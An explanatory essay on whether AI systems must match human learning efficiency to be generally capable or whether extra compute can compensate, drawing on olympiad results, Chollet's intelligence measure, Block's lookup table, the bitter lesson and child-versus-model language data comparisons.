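# Must capable AI match human efficiency, or can extra compute produce work of human quality?

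## The question and the terms it uses

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly produce work of similar quality in very different ways. A person learns a trade or a science through some years of teaching, reading and practice. The AI systems behind today's chatbots learn from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and a developer can have them attempt a problem hundreds of times and then submit one answer. Some researchers think a system cannot be generally capable, meaning competent across the range of work people do, until it learns and acts roughly as efficiently as people do. Others think extra computation can make up for lower efficiency. The disagreement matters for forecasting because a company that lacks an efficient learning method can still buy more computers.

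At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for example, pre-university students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems worth up to seven points each. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on models from the chip company NVIDIA, that officially took part in 2026. The IMO's own graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal, and students with the same score also earned gold.

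The student wrote one solution per problem, after whatever scratch work there was time for in the session. The system also gave the graders one solution per problem, six in all, but it began each problem by generating 384 candidate proofs. Two models then judged every candidate eight times each. If no candidate won full marks from all sixteen judgments, the system revised the most promising ones, making 192 new attempts per round for up to eight rounds in all. By the end of the contest it had generated 2.31 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a language model's input and output.

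Models have also outscored the best humans in other contests, using methods that generate many candidate answers. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, the model that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) present in *DeepSeekMath-V2* scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It started from 64 proofs per problem, checked each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, in a live run that the organisers did not supervise. The top contestant scored 498.27. The general version of the method writes up to 200 programs in a round and submits ten.

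All of these systems had also trained on far more text than a student ever reads. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the gap for leading models at nearly a million-fold. Does a difference like this limit what such systems can eventually do, or just make their work more expensive?

### Models, training and compute

A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. According to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model underneath the olympiad system has 550 billion parameters and uses about 55 billion of them to process each token.

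A language model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Everything a chatbot writes comes from this loop, including long intermediate work that the user may never see. The draw is usually random, so two attempts at the same problem tend to differ, and the second can succeed even if the first failed.

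Developers set a model's parameters by training it. In the first stage, pretraining, they run the model over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. This stage does not favour correct answers over common ones.

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the cycle used in a later stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a question and generates a group of candidate answers. A verifier gives each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The training software then changes the parameters to make answers like the successful ones more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle starts again with another question. In the broad sense, a verifier is anything that judges whether a candidate answer is right. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model*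 (2025) gives automatic tests for computer code and exact matching of answers in mathematics as common examples. A proof checker, a trained model or a person can also be a verifier. When Ficek and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models this way, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems at each step. They compiled and ran the programs, and rewarded only those that earned full credit.

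A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can still learn a task from instructions or examples in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning. This doesn't change the parameters, so the model loses what it learned once that input is gone, unless someone saves it and supplies it again.

Compute is the amount of calculation a system performs. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications that the chips carry out, or approximate it by tokens or dollars. Training compute is the calculation that developers spend once, to build the model. A standard approximation, which *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses for its own models, is

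C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training. A model with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. It grows with the length and number of attempts. It also depends on how much compute went into pretraining, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains. On the paper's assumptions, a developer who uses ten times as much pretraining compute will have a model with about three times as many parameters, trained on about three times as much data. Each token then takes about three times as much compute to produce, because every use runs through those parameters. Making ten times as many attempts with an existing model does not increase the compute used for pretraining.

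A model's attempts at a problem can count as either inference compute or training compute. The olympiad system used inference compute to write hundreds of proofs during the contest, which did not change its parameters. Attempts made during reinforcement learning count as training compute, and their effect carries over into every later use of the model.

### Four kinds of efficiency

Efficiency is the amount of some resource that a given result takes, so the word is ambiguous until someone names the resource.

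Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It depends on what counts as data. A program that learns chess only by playing against itself uses no human games but perhaps millions of its own, so it looks extremely inefficient if its own games count as data and extremely efficient if they don't.

Action efficiency is how few moves a system needs to work out and complete a task in an environment. The term comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a set of games without instructions, made to compare AI systems with people. The measure counts only moves that affect the game and excludes computation between moves, including reasoning and internal retries. The foundation lists data, time, compute and risk as other possible resources to consider, and calls reducing them all to a count of moves an "opinionated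 decision".

Energy efficiency is how little energy a system uses for a given piece of work. For a model, that energy includes the electricity used to run it and, in a full accounting, a share of the electricity used to train it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes that the training energy has to be spread over all the tokens the model later produces, so the share per token falls as use grows.

Compute efficiency is how little calculation a system needs to produce a given result. It works well for comparing one model with another, but comparing a model with a person is much harder because researchers don't agree on how many operations a brain performs.

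A system can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. Suppose a warehouse installs new stock-control software, and a clerk and an AI system each manage to release a stuck order using a screen neither has seen before. The clerk learned the job from a handful of worked examples, while the system trained on thousands. The clerk clicks around the new screen until the layout makes sense. The system computes several hundred possible sequences of clicks before each move and discards nearly all of them. The figures below are invented.

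| Resource | Clerk | AI system | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples needed to learn the job | 5 | 20,000 | Clerk |
| Clicks needed on the new screen | 60 | 30 | System |
| Energy for this order | 10 watt-hours | 200 watt-hours, plus a share of training | Clerk |
| Calculation for this order | No agreed figure | 10¹⁷ FLOP | No ranking |

If a second AI system also took 30 clicks but used a tenth of the computation, its compute efficiency would be higher than the first system's and its action efficiency would be the same.

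The first row also changes with scale. If 5,000 warehouses install the same software, the 5,000 clerks who would otherwise do the work need 25,000 worked examples in total. The software still needs only 20,000, because the company can copy it to every site once it is trained. Each clerk is still by far the more efficient learner, but the company needs fewer examples overall if it uses the software.

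### The two views

The requirement view holds that general capability needs efficiency near the human level. Its supporters tend to point to work that nobody could have prepared the worker for. If only three examples exist, a learner that needs thousands is stuck. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, lists data efficiency among six problems that researchers must solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think and learn with human competence. The Wellesley College web page *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that present language models do not learn as a general intelligence would. It compares them with a four-month-old child, who will learn to speak without downloading Wikipedia.

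*ARC-AGI-3* goes further by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". This follows François Chollet's proposal to define intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills. The requirement view is then true by definition, whatever inefficient systems turn out to do. Evidence can bear on the view if it is stated as a prediction that there is some work people do well that inefficient systems will not do well, however much compute their owners add.

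The substitution view holds that extra compute can make up for lower efficiency and still yield work of human quality. Much of its appeal is economic. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the case with a thought experiment about a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could afterwards work on only one project at a time. A company can afford to train a model that way, because it spreads the cost over billions of later sessions. (The essay's author doubts that this covers jobs full of problems unlike anything in the training data.)

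A defender of substitution can also point to advantages that people lack. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that when AI systems first match people at AI research, they will still generalise less well and need more data, but will compensate by thinking faster and running more copies in parallel. Someone who holds the substitution view can still want a more efficient system, because it would be cheaper to build and run.

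### Three questions in one

"Does AI need human-level efficiency?" can mean at least three things, and a person can consistently give a different answer to each.

Matching human efficiency is necessary in principle if there is any work of human quality that a less efficient system could not produce with any amount of compute. Someone who thinks such work exists has to say what computation cannot supply. A natural candidate is information, because when only a few observations of something new are available, more calculation can extract more from them but cannot add new ones. Someone who thinks no such work exists has to explain why extracting more from those observations would be enough, or where else the missing information would come from.

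Whether AI needs human efficiency in practice depends on the budget, which includes data and chips as well as money, electricity and time. A method that would find the right answer after more attempts than all the world's computers could make in a century succeeds in principle but is too slow to use. The practical answer can also change from year to year, as hardware gets cheaper or training makes a correct first attempt more likely.

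Human efficiency may be needed for some kinds of work and not others. A task that recurs millions of times, unlike one that comes up once, gives a company reason to collect data for it and spreads the cost of training over many uses. It also matters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and when. The olympiad system could discard hundreds of failed proofs without hurting its score, and lost only the computation spent on them. A negotiator who makes a bad offer cannot withdraw it unnoticed and try hundreds more. One could therefore accept that extra compute can make up for lower efficiency in contest mathematics but not in negotiation, or accept it for both and still think it too expensive.

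If some kind of work requires human-level efficiency even with unlimited compute, it also requires it on any real budget. The reverse does not hold, so a system's failure at today's prices does not settle whether unlimited compute would be enough.

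## Capability as output and intelligence as efficient learning

A person who plays chess at master level can almost certainly learn other hard things, because they had to learn chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that we can't infer the same about a machine, because a developer can give a program great skill at chess without giving it any ability to learn something else. He concludes that researchers should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Much of the theory behind the requirement view comes from this paper.

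### How developers can buy skill

Chollet describes two ways to "buy" skill. One is to build knowledge of the task into the system, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. What they learned from building it applied to little beyond chess and similar board games.

Developers can also make a program more skilled by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations in a table, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its move. It can generalise only to situations close to those it has stored, and adding entries doesn't let it generalise further from any one of them. Yet such a program could play any video game well, because the game can generate as many situations as the table needs.

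Chollet thought the deep learning models of 2019 worked much like this table. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Chollet allowed that later methods might generalise better, but thought high scores alone would not show that they did.

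### How the measure works

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His formula accounts for what the learner knew at the start, what it experienced during practice, and how much the test differs from that practice.

Chollet measures all of these as amounts of information. The algorithmic complexity of a piece of data s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s given t as input, so it is small if t already contains most of the information needed to produce s. He also treats the solution to a task as a program, and S is the shortest adequate solution.

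The scope is the set of tasks that count, each with a value. Chollet doesn't think any learner is general over every conceivable task. People, for instance, are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. He therefore chooses tasks that matter to people and compares machines with people on those.

Priors are the relevant knowledge that the learner has before practice begins. If L₀ is the learner at that moment, then

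P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S)

P is 0 if the learner starts with nothing useful and 1 if it already contains the whole solution. Knowledge of other subjects hardly raises P, so a system loses almost nothing by having read a lot of unrelated material.

Experience, E, is the relevant and new information that the learner receives during practice, also divided by H(S). Each step of practice counts as the amount of information a perfect learner could have gained from it. If a slow learner misses information and has to see it again, it is counted again, so E can rise above 1.

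Generalization difficulty, G, measures how much of the solution is still missing after practice. If T is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice situations, then

G = H(S | T, L₀) / H(S)

When T already handles the test, G is 0 and the task needs no generalisation. Chollet illustrates the opposite case with three points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled "false" and both 0.15 and −0.1 are labelled "true". Someone who has seen only −0.75 and 0.15 might adopt the simplest rule, that positive numbers are true, and then get −0.1 wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

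The formula combines these parts as

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × G / (P + E)]

The full version also averages over possible courses of practice, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. Suppose S is 1,000 bits long, G is 0.5, and two learners each start with 200 relevant bits, so that P is 0.2. One learner absorbs 300 bits from practice the first time it sees them, so its E is 0.3 and G / (P + E) is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The other has to see the same 300 bits four times, so its E is 1.2 and the ratio is 0.5 / 1.4, or about 0.36, even though both end up equally skilled. A program whose developers built in the whole solution has a G of 0, so it scores 0 however well it performs.

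No program can compute H in general, so anyone using the formula has to approximate it. Chollet recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge and can reach the same level of skill, and measuring how much experience each needs to get there.

Chollet's 2019 formula has no term for the amount of computation a learner uses. A learner that works out a rule from three examples by testing a trillion candidate programs gets the same score as one that sees the rule at once, if both started with the same knowledge. Chollet discusses compute, time, energy and risk separately, as factors that other researchers might add. His measure is therefore a refined form of sample efficiency, and a developer can improve a system's score by using more compute to extract information from the same few examples.

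The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark series that began with Chollet's paper, has since taken a stricter position. In 2025, it began to report cost alongside scores with *ARC-AGI-2*. *ARC-AGI-2* acknowledges that brute-force search could eventually solve its puzzles, but says that this "would not represent true intelligence".

### Definitions by output

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". It describes a popular alternative definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, as a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence".

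That alternative defines AGI by output, meaning what the system gets done. Alan Turing's 1950 test is an older definition of this kind. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Neither the judge nor an employer has to know how much training the machine had. Profit can also measure output. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI seems to tie AGI to a certain level of profit, according to *AI Learning Efficiency*.

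These definitions can classify the same system in opposite ways. Suppose a company builds a system that does nearly all paid work to a professional standard, after training on thousands of examples of every task, and that it needs thousands more for each new kind of task. The system is an AGI by the economic definition but not by the ARC Prize one. A four-year-old learns quickly but could not do any of the jobs. Two people could agree on every fact about the child and the system and still disagree about which is more intelligent.

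Chollet says he offers his definition to help researchers build better tests, not as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to him in question-and-answer form, takes a position that seems reasonable. It doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of it.

Some of Chollet's and the foundation's claims are about what systems can do, and would matter under any definition of intelligence. Chollet warns against inferring a machine's skill at one task from its skill at another. If he is right, a forecaster should not read a high score as evidence of general competence. The foundation also holds that a system must be able to acquire skills to speed up innovation. Other arguments combine claims about what systems can do with claims about what a word means. *AI Learning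 Efficiency* argues that a system without the capacity to learn would be narrow "by definition", but this doesn't establish which jobs the system would fail at.

### From unfamiliar tasks to human efficiency

Stated as a claim about what systems can do, the requirement view rests on an argument like this:

1. A generally capable system has to cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for.
2. Such tasks supply little data.
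3. So the system has to learn from little data.
4. So it has to learn about as efficiently as a person.

The claim about unprepared tasks is plausible if "general" covers everything people do, but it is less clear that most paid work consists of such tasks. Chollet himself accepts skill at a known task as the right measure when the system is wanted only for that task. Preparation is also a matter of degree. A clerk using new stock-control software has used other software, and a system trained on thousands of programs is partly prepared in the same way. Broader training leaves fewer entirely new tasks, although nobody can list the rest in advance.

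Some unfamiliar tasks supply plenty of data. A video game is new to everyone on the day of its release, but a program that can run copies of it might play ten million rounds by the end of the week. Doctors who see the first patients with a new disease can't generate more cases to learn from. Data is scarce when trials are slow, expensive or impossible to undo. Chollet wants intelligence tests to avoid tasks for which a developer can generate new data at will. That makes sense for measuring learning, but a worker who could generate the data would do so.

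Where data about a task is scarce, a system has to learn that task from little data, but it can already have trained on large amounts of other data. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child hears at most about 105 million words by the age of four, generously assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, while language models train on billions of tokens. Yet a model that needed all those tokens for its general knowledge might still learn a new form or procedure from three examples in its input.

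People don't start from nothing either. Chollet attributes their ability to learn fast partly to innate assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space. Training might give a model a substitute for what evolution gave people. *AI Learning Efficiency* counters that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, too little to store much knowledge of language, so people must have inherited a better way of learning. If so, people learn more efficiently than models over a lifetime, but a trained model might still be able to learn its next task from three examples.

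The step from "little data" to "about as efficiently as a person" is the weakest. People can do the task, so they need no more examples than it supplies. The system can do it too as long as it needs no more than that number. The task therefore requires the system to be about as efficient as a person only if people need nearly all the examples supplied.

Suppose a clerk needs 5 worked examples to learn a job, and the warehouse has 200 on file. A system that needs 150 can still learn the job, even though it is only one-thirtieth as sample-efficient as the clerk. If the warehouse has only 6 examples, the system cannot learn it. The system may also have more examples available than any one clerk, because copies at different sites can pool theirs.

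A defender of the requirement view can reply that much human work is like the warehouse with six examples. People often start on something new as soon as they have just enough evidence to attempt it, and the full range of human work is bound to include such tasks. This seems right, and a system does need something near human sample efficiency for those tasks. How common they are is an empirical question. The argument also doesn't show that the system needs human compute or energy efficiency, since a system that learned from six examples by doing a million times as much calculation as the clerk would still meet the requirement.

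### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes Turing's test by pure storage, with no efficiency at all. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one side's remarks are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

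Block's point was about the concept of intelligence. The machine always answers sensibly, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine would score zero on Chollet's measure, since it starts with the whole solution.

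The machine is also impossible to build. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible conversations of 1,000 characters (perhaps 200 words), and each additional character multiplies that number by 27. Block estimated the number for a conversation of 100 sentences at about 10¹⁵⁰⁰, which he noted is more than the number of particles in the universe. He did not consider this a problem, because his argument required only that the machine be logically possible.

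In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the same table to ask whether anyone could actually write a program that passes. He was replying to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that computers cannot do what human mathematicians do. Aaronson points out that the table is finite even if a conversation runs to 10²⁰ bits, so a computer with enough memory could follow it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) explains that such a table uses memory to reduce computation to a minimum. Anyone who thinks that machines must fail therefore has to make a claim about resources, such as that any program that passes will need memory or time that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, and little hope of proving it with present mathematics even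 if it is true.

A machine that holds a conversation in the real universe must therefore be far more efficient than a lookup table. Some philosophers go further and argue that a compact program would need abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason, which would make it a better candidate for having a mind. Aaronson finds the idea interesting but is reluctant to take a position.

The table example rules out exponential growth, in which each addition to the task multiplies the resources needed, but it doesn't show that a program has to be as efficient as a person. A program that did a million times as much work as a person for every sentence would add six zeros to the work in a conversation, while the table's size has more than 1,400 zeros. Aaronson compares exponential with polynomial growth (growth like a fixed power of the length, such as its square) because smaller gaps depend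 too much on the details of technology. The requirement view is about those smaller gaps. The 550-billion-parameter model behind the olympiad system can respond to any prompt of 1,000 characters, though perhaps less well than a person would, and is already on the feasible side of Aaronson's line.

Aaronson relays a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program might exist even though finding it would take exponential resources. Inference would then take little compute, but training would be infeasible. Today's chatbots are some evidence against this, at least for ordinary conversation, because developers found them by training.

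### Search and the bitter lesson

Exponential growth is also a problem for systems that search for answers instead of storing them. If a problem takes 20 steps and offers 10 options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Block quotes the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that intelligence consists in keeping search from growing exponentially. They otherwise define intelligence by output. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends under varied and difficult conditions. They add that general intelligent action has to happen "within some limits of speed and complexity".

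With invented figures, the number of sequences to try depends on guidance as follows:

| Options tried at each step | 20 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no guidance) | 10²⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |
| 2 (a trained system) | about 1 million | about 10¹⁸ |
| 1.2 on average (an expert) | about 38 | about 56,000 |

On the 20-step problem, the system tries about 27,000 times as many sequences as the expert, but a computer that tests a billion sequences a second would finish in about a thousandth of a second. On the 60-step problem, the same computer would need more than 36 years. Extra compute can make up for weaker guidance on short problems, but the gap widens with every step. It widens more slowly, or not at all, if the system can check its work along the way and drop bad options before they multiply. This example supports the requirement view better than the lookup table does, because a moderate difference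 in efficiency, rather than a total lack of it, becomes decisive once the problem is long enough.

Block distinguishes between avoiding exponential growth altogether and postponing it long enough to finish the task, and suspects that human minds may only postpone it. If intelligence required avoiding it, people might not qualify. Aaronson gives the example of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, which, as far as anyone knows, is hard for both people and ordinary computers, though computers are better at it. So a person or a machine has to narrow the search enough to finish with the resources available, and a machine may have far more resources than a person does.

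In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds that general methods that use a lot of computation have won "by a large margin", mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their methods to get more out of it. Soon far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes theirs. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

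Sutton's advice conflicts with Chollet's on what to build into AI systems. Chollet recommends building in the basic assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space that people are born with. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton advises against building in simple theories of space and objects, and wants systems that can discover such things for themselves.

Sutton and Chollet also draw different lessons from Kasparov's defeat. Sutton recalls that massive, deep search won the match, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess. Chollet concludes that champion-level chess has little to do with general intelligence. These readings are compatible, because computation produced better play than the best human's, as the substitution view would predict, but the machine could do almost nothing else.

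Chess is a favourable case for Sutton, though, because a computer that knows the rules can generate as many positions as it needs and determine who has won. Cheaper computation helps much less when observations are scarce.

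## How much more data models need than people

Whether observations are scarce depends partly on how many the learner needs. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes about 210 million words, and he uses the round figure of 200 million. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Two points in that range give

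10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion ÷ 200 million = 500,000

For Patel's ratio to be "close to a million fold", a model would have to be trained on about 200 trillion tokens. He treats a word as one token, although many words take two, so the ratio could be as low as half his figure. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several totals published by developers of open models, from 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Those are 74,000 and 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

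Researchers who study child language put the number of words heard in the early years well below the generous 105 million by age four that *AI Learning Efficiency* allowed. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports an average of 1,537 words an hour spoken to the child in transcripts from the homes of 42 children. At 12 waking hours a day, a child would hear about 20 million words by age three. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects three estimates for age five, which are 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. If a five-year-old speaks fluently after hearing 30 million words, a 15-trillion-token training set contains 500,000 tokens for each word the child has heard.

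These ratios compare learners with different abilities, since the five-year-old can't write software or summarise a contract. The leading models' training data covers more subjects than anyone could study, so a large total can mean that a model learns slowly, learns more, or both. One way to separate these explanations is to train a model on only as much language as a child gets, then test both on something children can do.

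### Models trained on a child's share of language

In the BabyLM challenge, a contest that began in 2023, researchers train the best model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best models score 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, according to a review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*. People judging individually score close to 90%.

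A model trained on roughly as many words as a child encounters can come fairly close to people on ordinary grammar. But only about 10% of the text used to train the best of these models was speech to children, so its input was unlike a child's. Models in the contest also read their text several times. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words has processed a billion. The organisers defended the repeated passes by noting that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers never justified the comparison.

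The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front and leaves "is" in place. A child who moved "is" because it comes first would say "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Sentences that rule out this mistake make up well under 1% of what children hear, yet children follow the correct rule consistently from about age four and a half.

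Yang and colleagues trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words and tested them on this rule and three others. The smaller training sets were mostly transcribed speech. The last column gives their results for the original GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 7 billion words. Scores are percentages, and guessing gives 50.

| Rule | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M | GPT-2 |
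|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which verb moves in a yes/no question | 55 | 53 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
| Which parts of a sentence a "who" or "what" question can ask about | 68 | 79 | 76 | 82 | 95 |
| Whom "himself" or "herself" refers to | 53 | 57 | 62 | 73 | 78 |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 65 | 62 | 75 | 92 | 44 |

Training on ten times as much text didn't make the models better at yes/no questions. Even GPT-2, trained on more than a hundred times the highest estimate of the language a five-year-old has heard, got about one pair in five wrong. The amount of text isn't the only factor, though, since GPT-2 did worse than guessing on "wanna", probably because the word is rare in writing. The children also took different tests from the models, so the table can't show exactly how much more data the models need.

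The researchers then tried to give their models a head start. They trained one on strings of nested brackets before it saw any English, guided another with diagrams of sentence structure, and had a third attend mostly to nearby words at first, to imitate a child's limited memory. These changes improved grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four rules. Better teaching material also does not clearly explain why children need less data. Bazin and colleagues found mixed results from training models on speech to children instead of ordinary text, and ordering the text by hand from simple to complex has not reliably helped either.

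In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on what individual children hear, using transcripts from cameras that young children in 20 English-speaking families wore at home. Models trained on a single family's transcripts averaged about 55% on a simple grammar test. The best model trained on all 20 families' transcripts reached 67% after 2.8 million tokens, which is about five months of listening at Frank's average rate. The models scored at chance on tests of everyday knowledge. Scores on those tests rose when the researchers used up to 200 million words of artificial dialogue, which they suspect covers more of the world than conversation at home does.

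In a follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained separate models on 100,000 words, a few days' worth, from each of 16 children. Each model predicted new conversations from its own child's home better than those from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of the advantage came from words absent from the model's training text, such as names and household terms. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words showed much the same pattern. Mixing text from more children without increasing the total improved prediction across homes but did not clearly improve grammar. With this little text, a model seems to learn mostly a household's vocabulary and phrases, and some of the benefit of more data comes from covering more words.

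### Children learn faster as they go

A total word count gives equal weight to the first million words a child hears and the twentieth million. Frank tested whether they are equally useful, using checklists on which parents had repeatedly marked the words their child could say. The checklists covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

In his model, each word is a bucket that fills as the child hears more language, and harder words have bigger buckets. The odds that a child says a particular word grow with age like this:

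odds ∝ age^κ

An hour of listening adds the same amount at any age if κ is 1, and adds more at later ages if κ is greater than 1. Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 12, a child who has a 25% chance of saying a word at 20 months has about a 50% chance at 22 months. With κ at 1, the chance at 22 months would be only about 27%. When Frank fixed κ at 1, his model predicted that children would take more than twenty years to learn the words they typically learn before age three.

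Frank then trained small GPT-2 models on between half a million and 24 million words of conversation with children. Their κ was about 1. Each doubling of the data, whether from one million words to two or from ten million to twenty, removed about a fifth of the remaining gap between the models' predictions and the best possible ones.

The study is good evidence that children and small language models improve along differently shaped curves, which would explain how a gap that is modest after a few million words becomes enormous later. It is weaker evidence about the cause. Children's memory and processing speed improve in these years, so some of the acceleration may come from growing up rather than from learning more language. The checklists also record what children say, which is not quite what they know. And the models had only 124 million parameters. Larger models can use a new word after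 seeing it once in their input, but Frank notes that this ability typically appears only after far more data than a child receives.

### What the count leaves out

One objection is that evolution shaped the brain, so people had hundreds of millions of years of training before they were born. Patel and *AI Learning Efficiency* both reply that the genome is too small to hold the result. A model with 550 billion parameters, like the one behind the olympiad system, takes up 1.1 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 1,500 times as much as the whole genome. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and the brain then forms its connections from experience.

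*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* accepts the limit and considers what a small genome could still provide. Its best candidate is a set of inborn rewards, such as curiosity. A reward for novelty helped a program called Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari titles. The post adds that evolution took a very long time to produce such rewards, so developers would need some resources to find equivalents. That seems right, but they would need to find a better learning method only once, and each system built with it would then need less data. Evolution may therefore explain why people need less data than models, but models still need more.

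A better objection is that people also see, hear and touch. The post's appendix works this out for a 12-year-old. The optic nerve of each eye has about a million fibres, which carry around 10 bits a second each. The two eyes see much the same scene, so the appendix multiplies one eye's total by 1.2 instead of 2, and it allows 200 million waking seconds:

12 million bits per second × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

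A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model. An earlier estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun was higher because he assumed 10 bytes per second for each fibre instead of 10 bits.

Vision supplies the great majority of these bits, so people who cannot see are a natural test. Yang and colleagues note that blind children still learn language. Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience and AI researcher, comments on the post that people born blind or deafblind are basically as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. He gives no source, but Patel makes the same point about blind people and deaf people, and adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words.

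If a child can lose most of the bits of sensory data and still learn to speak, a count of bits greatly overstates what the senses contribute to language. The senses may still help, because blind children touch things, move around and hear people talk about what is happening, so they can attach words to experience in a way that a text-only model can't. Byrnes also points out that many leading models train on images, which ought to be counted in their training data.

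Comparing adults with untrained networks is also unfair because adults already know a great deal. The program AlphaStar needed about 18 years' worth of recorded human games and an estimated 13,300 years of play against itself to reach the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. A person can become competitive in under a year, but starts out knowing about armies, maps and opponents.

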